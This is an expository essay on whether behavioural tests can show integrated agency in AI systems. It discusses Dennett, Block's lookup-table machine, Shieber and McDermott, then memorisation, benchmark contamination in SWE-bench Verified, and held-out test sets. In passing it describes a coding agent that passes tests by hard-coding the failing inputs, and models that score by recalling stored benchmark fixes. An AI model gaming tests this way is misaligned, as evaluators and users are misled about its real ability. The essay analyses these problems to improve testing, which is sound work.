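# Whether behavioural tests can establish integrated agency in AI systems

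## What integrated agency is and what can imitate it

In philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts in order to bring something about. The term is applied to animals, companies and chess programs, and more recently to software built around large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots. Integrated agency is narrower because it requires a system to connect its goals, its knowledge of its situation, its expectations of what its actions will do, and the actions it then takes. Researchers usually look for agency with behavioural tests, which use only what a system does in response to inputs, not how it works inside. These tests are limited because a system can act as an agent would while having little of an agent's internal machinery.

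Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a flat across the river, and the parcel arrives on time. The robot may have consulted a map, worked out what would happen on each of several routes and picked the fastest. It may have followed a list of turns that an engineer stored for this address. Or it may have used cues that usually work, such as staying on the wide road and going where the other vans go. Someone who sees only the delivery cannot tell which method it used. If the city closes the bridge, the planner should head for the next one, while the list-reader drives up to the barrier and stops. The cue-follower might do either, depending on where the other vans go.

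Each of these robots has a policy, which is the complete rule that gives its action for every input or history of inputs, however the robot implements it. Two robots can have exactly the same policy even if one computes its actions and the other retrieves them from storage. The planner also has a world model, which is information that can be used to predict how the environment changes after each action. The list of turns lacks this information. It includes "left at the church", for example, but nothing about what lies to the right.

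Three things can pass for integrated agency. A response table stores an output for each possible input or history and computes nothing else. The list of turns is a small part of such a table; a complete one would also have entries for the closed bridge and everything else that could happen on the way. A memorised pattern is a regularity stored from training that gives right answers near the training examples and fails away from them. A robot trained in a city where every bridge has a twin two streets upstream would handle the closure well, but would go badly wrong in a city with one bridge. In model-free choice, a system picks an action by how much reward it has brought in the past, without predicting its consequences. After a year of rewards for turning at the pharmacy, such a robot keeps turning there when the customer has moved, until enough failed trips weaken the habit. Real systems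 can mix all three with some genuine planning, which is partly why they are hard to judge.

### A working definition and what would count against it

Agency has no settled definition to test against. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out that even leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. A program with enough stored routines could meet OpenAI's definition. Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time.

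Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also give up on a canonical definition. They list seven capacities that a system may have to varying degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning and autonomy. Their claim that these form a "functional kind" is more useful to a tester. It means that the capacities in combination let a system pursue a goal over time and through changing circumstances. They attribute a modest degree of agency to a sponge larva, which swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor, but none to a grain of sand carried by the current, even if it moves in a similar pattern.

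For the purpose of designing tests, integrated agency can be defined as goals, a record of the situation, prediction of consequences, choice and error correction working together in one system, so that a change in one alters the others appropriately. This definition does not require a system to choose its own goals. A courier who takes addresses from a dispatcher is still an agent, and Chai and Railton note that humans specify most of the goals of present AI systems.

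| Component | In the delivery task | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The robot works toward getting the parcel to the right person | The customer changes the address, the robot confirms the message, and it drives to the old address |
| Record of the situation | It keeps track of where it is, what it carries and what it has tried | It returns again and again to a gate it has already found locked |
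| Prediction of consequences | It works out what each available action would lead to | Its forecasts are no better than chance for any action it has not tried before |
| Choice | It takes the action whose predicted result best serves the goal | It forecasts correctly that the tunnel is faster, has no reason to avoid it, and takes the slow road |
| Error correction | It notices that events did not match its forecast, and revises | It finds the lift broken and keeps planning routes through the lift |

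None of these observations settles the matter alone, since people also forget, hesitate, and repeat actions that have already failed. A run of such failures is much stronger evidence, provided the system had the information and the means to do better. The clause about parts working together needs a separate check. A robot's traffic module might correctly forecast the closure of the bridge while its route planner never receives the forecast. A tester who examines the two modules separately will pass both. The word "appropriately" also matters, because a new address should change the robot's route but not its map.

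None of the five components is defined in terms of experience, so a test of integrated agency does not address whether a system is conscious.

### Behaviour, mechanism and the causal definition

Philosophers disagree about what a behavioural test could establish because they disagree about what agency is. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it works as its maker intended, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its position and want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett argues that a system whose behaviour this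 last strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really does have beliefs and desires. They are objective facts about the system, but only the success of the strategy can confirm them. On this view, a good enough behavioural test is the best possible evidence of agency.

One worry is that the strategy works on too many things. Dennett himself applies it to clams and to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and he retells an electrician's account of lightning that wants to find the best way to ground. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a restriction he called the unity condition, under which talk of wants is justified only where it unifies cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. For example, an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical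 or mechanical explanation covers just those cases, but saying that the animal wants food does unify them.

Others hold that the right internal organisation is a requirement, whatever the behaviour. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, compares this approach to a physiologist's and the behavioural one to a field biologist's, and finds a fault in each. The physiologist tends to demand the architecture of familiar agents, such as language-based reason or a central nervous system, with no argument that other architectures could not do the job. The field biologist over-attributes: people in a famous experiment by Heider and Simmel in 1944 saw agency in geometric figures moving about. Wong thinks both kinds of evidence are necessary, but the tie-break goes to mechanism. If someone discovered that a system had no plausible internal basis for agency, Wong argues, we would withdraw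 the attribution even though the system had met strict behavioural criteria. (Ned Block's imagined machine, which holds every sensible reply in storage, is the standard case.)

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a measurable version of the mechanism view. They argue that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes the criterion for agency and mimicry meets it. They instead classify systems by how they transform information. A Class I system maps input directly to output and has no memory. A Class II system has internal states, so past inputs affect its response, but it combines past and present by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the system's own activity changes that rule. Kagan and colleagues hold that Class III is necessary but not sufficient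 for agency, so the scheme can show that a system lacks agency but not that it has it.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) takes a position between these camps. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug would, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition is behavioural, since it does not require any particular internal structure. But it depends on what the system would do under changed conditions, and a record of what the system actually did may contain no evidence of that.

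In their smallest example of such an experiment, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. With probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the ice is changed so that *p* = 0.25, the mouse usually slides the wrong way and the two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants cheese should then start choosing left. If it does, its choice depends on the effects of its actions.

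The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions that the system can learn about before it settles its policy, for instance because the new ice stays in place over many trials, from interventions made afterwards without its knowledge. Failure to adapt to the second kind shows nothing about whether the system is an agent.

### A thermostat and a language-model agent

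Dennett accepts the thermostat as an agent, if a modest one, that turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. Bennett's condition excludes it, because a single account of a switch and a temperature sensor covers everything it does. Kagan and colleagues also exclude it. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, neither of which is enough for agency. The distinction is odd, because engineers commonly use "bang-bang" for on/off control. For Kenton and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the system includes the process that created the thermostat. The installed thermostat is not an agent on its own, because it would go on doing the wrong thing if the heater were replaced with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known of the change, so the thermostat and the process that created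 it together count as an agent.

A language-model agent is a harder case. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software that passes the model inputs, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions. The intentional stance predicts its behaviour well over short periods. If a user asks the agent to repair a failing program, we can predict much of what it does next by assuming that it wants the tests to pass and believes the fault is in a certain file. If a slight change of wording makes it act differently, the prediction fails and the case for attributing that desire and belief to it weakens.

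On the mechanism view, the question is open. Developers normally freeze a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. The released model then looks like a fixed rule working on changing states, which is Class II. But text early in a task can alter how the model treats everything later, and one could fairly call that a change of rule. Wong thought that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning suggested it had goals "in some sense", and that nobody understood how the learning architecture produced the abilities users see.

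Under the causal definition, whether a frozen language model is an agent depends on what one calls the policy. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement and then frozen is generally not an agent, while the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy under different conditions. By that standard a frozen language model is not an agent, since its rule for responding to all possible histories never changes. Within a single task, however, someone can tell it that the "delete" command now only archives files, and it may well act differently from then on. A rule that listed what a person would do after every possible history would not change either, so the definition has to be applied to a narrower decision rule that new information can alter. Kenton and colleagues accept that modelling choices matter in this way, since which variables a modeller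 includes, and how coarsely, can affect whether their procedure finds an agent. Testers face the further problem that a complete response table would also appear to adapt, because it has an entry for the history in which someone announces the change.

### Unstable agents or thin tests

Some researchers doubt that a language-model agent is one continuing thing that could have goals. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that an agent must be identifiable, continuous within a session, persistent across sessions and consistent. They doubt that language models meet these conditions. A model keeps nothing between calls unless someone supplies it again, the same prompt can produce different outputs, and small changes of wording can produce large changes of behaviour. The model also receives everything as text, so an ambiguous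 description can change the situation it is responding to. Putting the earlier conversation back into the prompt helps, but the apparent persistence then depends on whoever trims and summarises that history. Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure identity and consistency before, during and after deployment, but they do not want people to stop using these systems.

Perrier and Bennett's argument is strong against the bare model but weaker against the model with its harness. The working definition requires a record of the situation somewhere in the system, and a file of notes is enough if the system consults it. Randomness doesn't rule out integrated agency either, since a robot that takes one bridge on Monday and another on Tuesday may have the same goal both days. If rephrasing the address changed the robot's destination, that would be much stronger evidence against integrated agency.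 A behavioural test can check for this, and Perrier and Bennett themselves expect to rely mainly on outputs, because they think nobody can reliably identify agentic behaviour from a model's internal activity.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that the problem lies in the tests. Let *M* be a score and φ a property of interest, such as the strategy a system uses. If two policies have the same *M* but different φ, the score does not identify the property. For example, one coding agent might write special cases for the failing inputs while another finds and repairs the general fault, and both would pass every test the developer supplied. Cherep and colleagues propose an additional measure *B*, drawn from the sequence of actions, that differs whenever φ differs. For the coding agents, *B* might be the size and structure of the edits.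 They also propose altering the environment under controlled conditions and observing what changes in response.

In robotics, Raffin and colleagues compared walking controllers trained by reinforcement learning with a simple oscillator that uses no sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added sensor noise, the trained controllers got sharply worse, but the oscillator kept working because it ignores its surroundings. Robustness alone is therefore poor evidence of agency. A test should include both changes that an agent ought to respond to and changes that it ought to ignore.

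The formula is also limited because it treats φ as a property of the policy, so two systems with the same policy must have the same φ. On the working definition, however, integrated agency is a property of how a system arrives at its actions. A planner and a complete response table could share a policy but arrive at their actions differently, and no *B* drawn from those actions would distinguish them.

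### Two meanings of "establish"

Whether that limit matters depends on what "establish" means. It can mean logical proof: the behaviour would be impossible without integrated agency. A single conceivable imitator defeats a claim of that kind, however far-fetched it is. Or it can mean strong evidence, the standard in most of science, where the behaviour is much more probable if the system has integrated agency than if it is any imitator that could actually exist. (Some researchers would stop both projects early, on the ground that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.)

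Probability theory says how much a result is worth in the evidential sense:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | integrated agency) / P(result | imitator)

Suppose a planning robot gets round a closed bridge 90% of the time and a cue-follower does so 30% of the time. One success multiplies the odds in favour of planning by 3. Five successes multiply them by 3⁵ = 243, but only if the closures differ enough that a cue that works once does not work every time. Five runs at the same bridge may provide little more evidence than one. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, which weakens the case for planning but does not disprove it. Kagan and colleagues make a similar point with poker, where the best player at the table can lose to bad cards.

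The likelihood ratio must be calculated separately for each imitator, because a result that a cue-follower is unlikely to produce may be easy for a system with a well-chosen memorised pattern. A complete response table with the planner's own policy is as likely as the planner to produce any given result, so the ratio is always 1. No test result can shift the odds between them, and the case against the table has to rest on whether anyone could build it.

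## Ruling out a complete table of responses

Most work on ruling out a complete response table concerns intelligence rather than agency. Its usual example is the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The arguments also apply to agency because they depend on how a machine produces its behaviour, not on what the behaviour is about.

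### Block's machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), set out to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of verbal inputs. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Block chose the word "capacity" to make the definition as hard to refute as possible, since people who are paralysed, or who pretend to be stupid, still have the capacity. His argument goes like this:

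1. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, because English has finitely many words.
2. Some of those strings are conversations in which everything one party says is sensible. A very large team with a very long time could in principle list them all in advance.
3. A simple machine could use the list. The judge types sentence A, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on.
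4. This machine replies sensibly whatever the judge types, so it has the capacity in the definition.
5. The machine is not intelligent. It only matches strings, and every clever remark it makes is one that a programmer thought of beforehand.

So a system can have the capacity without the intelligence. Block says his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". In a simpler version, the programmers store a single reply to each input, perhaps what one programmer's Aunt Bertha would say, and the judge's inputs select a path through a tree of possible conversations.

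The last premise is the one people dispute. Block supports it with a story about a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Anyone watching a single board would take Jones for a genius until they learned his method. Block claims only that at least one way of producing the behaviour, looking it up, doesn't count as intelligent. He doesn't require a machine to think the way people do, and he says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they traded with us and wrote for our journals but turned out to have quite different mental mechanisms.

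The argument also applies beyond typed conversation. A camera with a fixed number of pixels, each with a fixed number of possible values, can deliver only finitely many image sequences in an hour. In principle, someone could list a suitable movement for each sequence, and a delivery robot could operate by looking up its movements in that list.

The idea is older than Block's paper. In 1956 the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected to Turing's test because a machine could have "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli". Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, thinks this was the first statement of the argument.

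If a machine could conceivably pass the test by looking up its answers in a complete table of responses, then passing does not entail intelligence. By the same reasoning, no finite stretch of behaviour entails integrated agency. Passing may still be strong evidence.

### How large the table would be

Suppose the judge could say any of 1,000 sensible things at each of 100 turns. The table needs a branch for every possible sequence of inputs, or 1,000^100 = 10^300 branches. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if one atom could hold a whole branch, there would be too few atoms by the judge's 27th turn, when the number of branches reaches 10^81.

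A thousand inputs per turn is a low figure. Block started from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and arrived at 10^1500 strings for a conversation of 100 sentences. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted the messages of up to 500 characters that a judge could build from the 10,000 most common words, with small allowances for invented words and punctuation. He got about 10^367 for a single turn. Fifty such turns would need 10^18,350 branches. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, apparently a slip in the arithmetic, though it hardly matters at this scale.)

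The size of the table depends on how many different situations the tester could create, and a long or difficult test may allow very few. A fixed exam of 100 questions needs 100 entries. If a robot meets ten junctions and the tester opens one of four roads at each, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and a phone could store a response to each. When an environment always starts in the same state and always reacts to the same action in the same way, one list of moves is enough. This is how a replay program can score 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

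### Shieber's reply: random questions and limited storage

Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing a behavioural test does not logically entail intelligence. He proposes that we settle for slightly less than logical proof. He models this standard on the interactive proof, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering unpredictable questions.

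His example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A prover claims that two large graphs differ in structure, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier lacks the computing power to check this directly. She secretly picks one of the graphs at random, scrambles its labels, and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs differ, a prover who can compare them will always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, the scrambled copy could have come from either, and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right in all *k* rounds is 1 in 2^*k*, so a false claim has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten rounds.

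Shieber treats the Turing Test as analogous to an interactive proof, but does not claim that it is one in the strict mathematical sense. Like the verifier in such a proof, the judge asks questions that the machine cannot foresee. To rule out a table, the judge has to show that the machine would also have coped with most of the questions that nobody asked, and that no physical object could store that many answers.

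The first of these depends on sampling. Suppose a table covers half of all possible items and fails on the rest. If a tester draws 20 items at random, the table passes all of them with probability 0.5^20, or about one in a million. A table that covers 90% of the items passes all 20 about 12% of the time, and the tester would need 132 items to bring that down to one in a million.

Real systems make mistakes, as people do, and Shieber's calculation allows for this. He counts a system as having the general capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible inputs, and he requires sensible responses to 75% of the sample to pass. The probability that a system without this capacity passes a test of *k* random items is below *e*^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 items and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

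These figures hold only if the tester draws the items after the system is fixed and independently of what its makers stored. If the developer can add entries after seeing the items, the sample gives no evidence about the rest of the space. If the tester and the developer both use the same published question bank, a table that covers a minute fraction of all possible items may cover every item in the test. Many real benchmarks fail the independence condition because of contamination. The calculation also assumes that a missing entry means a wrong answer. On multiple-choice items with four options, a system that has a half-complete table and guesses the rest passes each item with probability 0.625, and all 20 about once in 12,000 attempts.

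Someone who reads about a test later has weaker evidence than the person who ran it. Shieber points out that an interactive proof convinces only the verifier, because only she knows that she chose her questions at random and kept them secret. A transcript would look the same if the judge had kept to topics that the machine's programmers had prepared, which researchers who work on language software call a "cooked demo". A machine can also fool a judge by passing the questions to somebody else and returning the answers, much as Jones did with his grandmasters.

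A lookup table could easily store the answers to the 20 sampled questions. But if the sample shows that a system would cope with half of 10^300 branches, a table would need 5 × 10^299 entries to do the same. No object could hold that many, so the system must do something other than look up its responses.

Shieber expresses this limit as a length of conversation. Each additional bit of unpredictable input doubles the number of branches, so a table with *S* bits of storage can cover only about log₂ *S* bits of input. In 2007 he assumed that every Planck volume, a region about 10^−35 metres across, could store one bit, and rounded the capacity of the observable universe up to 10^200 bits. A table that size could cover about 664 bits of input. English carries roughly 5 bits per word, allowing for how predictable words are in context, so 664 bits is about 133 words, or 40 seconds of speech at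 200 words a minute.

A supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) refines the estimate. Fetching a reply from a table the size of the universe would take billions of years. If the machine has to answer during the conversation, it can use only storage that a light signal can reach in that time, so the result no longer depends on the size or age of the universe.

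| Storage available to the table | Longest conversation it could cover | Words at 200 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| The whole observable universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds | 122 |
| Only what a light signal can reach in time, at the same density | about 27 seconds | 90 |
| A sphere one mile in radius, at the same density | 23.1 seconds | 77 |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a terabit (10^12 bits) per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds | 19 |

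Because the limit depends on a logarithm, large errors in the physics make little difference. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, Shieber's first estimate would rise from 40 seconds to about four minutes. The assumptions about the conversation need more care. A table's own replies add no branches, so if the judge does only half the talking, the conversation has to last about twice as long. The figure of 5 bits per word also assumes that the judge is free to say anything. A judge who follows a script, or who can only press one of four buttons, supplies far less unpredictable input per minute.

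### Block's answer on size

Block anticipated the objection that his machine is impossibly large, and replied that it need only be logically possible because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity for sensible replies, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, and having too few atoms to build the machine does not make it contradictory. He added that the machine might even be physically possible in a region where matter divides without limit. Shieber disputes this, because work in quantum gravity implies a limit on the information a region can hold, however finely its matter divides.

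Dennett suggested repairing the definition by counting the capacity as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources it needs. Block replied that this concedes his point, since the definition now refers to what happens inside the system. He also thought "avoids" was unclear. If it means that the explosion never happens, human brains might fail the condition, because they may only delay the explosion for long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, some version of Block's machine might qualify.

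Shieber accepts that the condition concerns a system's internal workings, but argues that behaviour can show whether a system meets it if we add a weak assumption about physics.

Block is right that passing a behavioural test does not logically prove intelligence, and no estimate of storage changes that. But Shieber is right that passing can still be good evidence, because a test of modest length with freely chosen, unpredictable inputs excludes a complete table for any system that someone could build. Such a table is overwhelmingly unlikely even before the test begins. Shieber concludes only that Block's argument fails to show that the Turing Test is insufficient for intelligence, not that the test is sufficient.

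### McDermott's reply: a table may be an optimised mind

McDermott instead attacks the premise that the table is obviously unintelligent, and he begins by asking where it came from. Block imagined programmers writing down every reply. McDermott objects that the machine would then be a recording of their minds. Suppose a crowd of actors sits behind the machine, each with a reply ready for one thing the judge might say next. The judge is plainly talking to the actors. Now suppose the actors prepare their replies two turns ahead, then three, and eventually for the whole hour. According to McDermott, the judge is still talking to them however far ahead they prepare. Block would reply that at some point the judge is no longer talking to them, because in his machine no signal from the judge ever reaches the people who thought of the replies.

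But a table could also come about without any actors. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program of ordinary size that models Aunt Bertha's mind and updates a store of beliefs after every message, and suppose such a program could be intelligent. McDermott shows how to convert it into a table by purely mechanical steps. The judge can type only finitely many different messages, so one can replace the general instruction "read the message and react to it" with a separate branch for each message. Within a branch the message is already known, so one can do the program's reasoning in advance, including drawing any random numbers it needs, and keep only the reply and the updated beliefs. One then repeats this for each later message, and the one-hour limit guarantees that the process ends. The result is Block's table, an enormous list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print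 that".

Compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, routinely make small changes of this kind. None of McDermott's steps alters what the program does, and he asks at which of them it stopped being intelligent. He also thinks our confidence in the answer rests on a bad comparison with a person who looks up square roots in a book without knowing what a square root is. The lookup routine is only one part of the machine, and he sees no reason to judge the whole by it.

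This is a good reason not to dismiss the table on sight, but a weaker reason to think that the table has whatever the original program had. Many small changes can add up to a large one, and steps that preserve behaviour need not preserve anything else. McDermott himself describes what happens to Aunt Bertha's beliefs. In the original program, a single record gives her husband's name as Herb, and every reply that mentions him depends on it. In the finished table the record is gone, and "Herb" appears separately in a huge number of branches. Someone could change the name in all later replies by editing the one record in the original program, but in the table they would have to find and edit every branch that contains it.

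Under the working definition, integrated agency requires that a change in one part alter the others appropriately. The original program could meet this requirement but the table could not, even though the two behave identically. McDermott would probably answer that the table still has the belief about Herb. He argues that, over a single hour, any belief amounts to a finite set of dispositions to reply in certain ways, and the table has all of them. The disagreement is therefore about whether a mental state is anything more than such a set.

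His argument is limited to tables that match a model of a possible mind. He thinks nearly all tables that arose by chance would print gibberish. For a table he would defend, the reasoning did take place, but someone did it earlier and stored the results. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues found an agent in the thermostat case only when they counted the process that designed the thermostat.

### Partial tables and compact patterns

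A real imitator doesn't need a stored response for every possible conversation. Block pointed out that most people would do badly in a long Turing Test, because they misread questions, get bored and ramble. A machine that only had to match them might combine a few stored trees with tricks like those of ELIZA, the program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for key words in a ranked list, turned "you" into "I", brought up earlier remarks when it had nothing better, and otherwise fell back on stock questions. It took about two hundred lines of code and had a reply to every possible input, so calculations showing that a complete table wouldn't fit in the universe don't rule it out, though people exposed it by talking to it for long enough.

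McDermott doubts that a few tricks could make the table small enough to fit inside a computer. He gives the example of a judge who says, "My name is Pradeep", and asks for the name later. A complete table needs a separate set of branches for every possible name, while a program with one storage slot needs only one set and fills in the name when the judge asks. This is a large saving, but it makes hardly any difference to a number as large as 10^18,350. McDermott argues that a programmer who added enough of these devices to make the table fit would have had to solve the ordinary problems of artificial intelligence.

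That may be right for a machine that has to handle any question, but most tests cover a much narrower range. Suppose a million stored exchanges cover 95% of what customers ask a delivery company. They are a negligible fraction of the possible questions in English, but a system containing only these exchanges would have a 36% chance of answering all of 20 randomly chosen customer enquiries. A random sample measures coverage of the population the tester drew it from, and a relatively small table can cover a narrow population.

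Compact patterns are harder to exclude than partial tables. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10^20 entries, yet the addition method children learn at school fits on a page. Language models compress similarly. By Shieber's formula, a complete table stored in a terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) could only cover inputs of up to 43 bits, or about nine words. A model of that size that talks sensibly for an hour is therefore not a complete table. It may have learned something like the school method, or only a memorised pattern.

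More test items from the same source do not help to tell these apart. The robot trained in a city of twin bridges needs almost no storage for its rule, "take the next bridge upstream", and the rule gives a response for every map. In cities of that kind, the robot will pass a test with 20 random closures or 20 million, so the tester has to include cities of another kind.

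## Choosing test items whose answers were not stored

No model could store a complete response table, but it could store part of one, and that part may include the test's answers. This matters for tests of agency as much as for exams, because a model that has seen a worked solution to a planning problem can reproduce the steps without predicting where any of them leads. Most of the evidence on stored answers comes from mathematics, programming and visual puzzles, where researchers can check answers automatically.

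### How much a model can memorise

A model can reproduce an answer exactly without having stored it. For example, a model that writes out 2^100 correctly may have memorised the number or worked it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines memorisation in terms of compression. A model has memorised a text to the extent that access to the model lets someone encode the text in fewer bits than they could by knowing only the general regularities of such texts. The paper counts knowledge of those regularities as generalisation.

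To measure capacity, they trained small GPT-2-type networks, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (or weights), on random strings, which have no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens, the units in which language models process text. Each token came from a set of 2,048, so a string carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the number of strings grew, the amount the networks stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. These are lower bounds, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

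The figure depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, and the low end comes from experiments on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives only about 0.8 bits, from a similar test on random data.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes (2.9 × 10^10 bits), if the figure still applies to a network hundreds of times larger than those in the experiment. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. That is some two thousand times its capacity, so it cannot have kept most of the text word for word.

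The model could still have stored many test items. At 5 bits per word, a question and answer totalling 100 words take up 500 bits, so the model has room for 58 million of them, or 13 million at the lowest estimate of capacity. Popular benchmarks contain a few hundred or a few thousand items. Limited capacity therefore rules out the complete table, but it is no reason to think the model hasn't stored a particular benchmark.

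A tester also can't easily check from outside whether a model was trained on an item. The standard method measures how well the model predicts the item and classes well-predicted items as training data. Morris and colleagues tried this on a network with 1.5 billion parameters. The method scored 0.96 when the network had trained on 19 million passages, but 0.55 when it had trained on 171 million, where 0.5 amounts to guessing. They calculate that today's models train on too much text for the method to work on an average passage. A benchmark item that hundreds of websites have copied may be easier to detect, and also more likely to be memorised. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) studied contamination during reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and receives rewards for right answers. It found that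 existing detectors did little better than random guessing, though its own method did better. A detector that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the items are new.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes a model's output shows that it had stored the answer. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that software engineers filtered from a larger collection and OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem describes a fault in a public Python project and includes the code from before the repair. The model has to write its own repair, which must pass tests it cannot see.

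OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The first sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter anyway in its written reasoning, and correctly guessed that the project had added it around version 4.1.

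OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official fix and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of it. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or their fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the text of a problem and its exact fix from only the problem's ID number. GPT-5 could have leaked the answers in its questions, so another model checked for this, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

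This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. It doesn't show how many of their successes depended on having seen them, since a model that can recite a repair might have been able to work it out anyway.

OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

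- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because o3 did poorly on them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16% of the 500. A system that failed those and solved every other problem would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Prior exposure becomes an advantage at scores near 84%. A model that has memorized the original repair can supply the function name that a faulty test requires, so a pass on such a problem is better evidence of exposure than of skill.

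OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Leading models' scores on its 731 public problems have also risen quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has audited that benchmark too. The rise could be due to better programming, contamination or both, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

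### Held-out sets and newly written items

The obvious remedy is a held-out set, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses in its benchmarks ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two held-out sets for ARC-AGI-2, a semi-private set of 120 puzzles for provisional rankings and a private set of 120 for final scores. To test commercial models, the Foundation has sent the semi-private puzzles to the companies' servers, which creates some risk of leakage.

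Test scores can reveal information about the items even if the items stay secret. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a system to a 120-item test. Each version has a true success rate of 50%, and their errors are independent. The best version will score about 61% by luck. If the developer keeps that version and reports its score, the test will have overstated its ability by about 11 points, even though nobody saw an item. This is a good reason to keep a second set of items for the final score.

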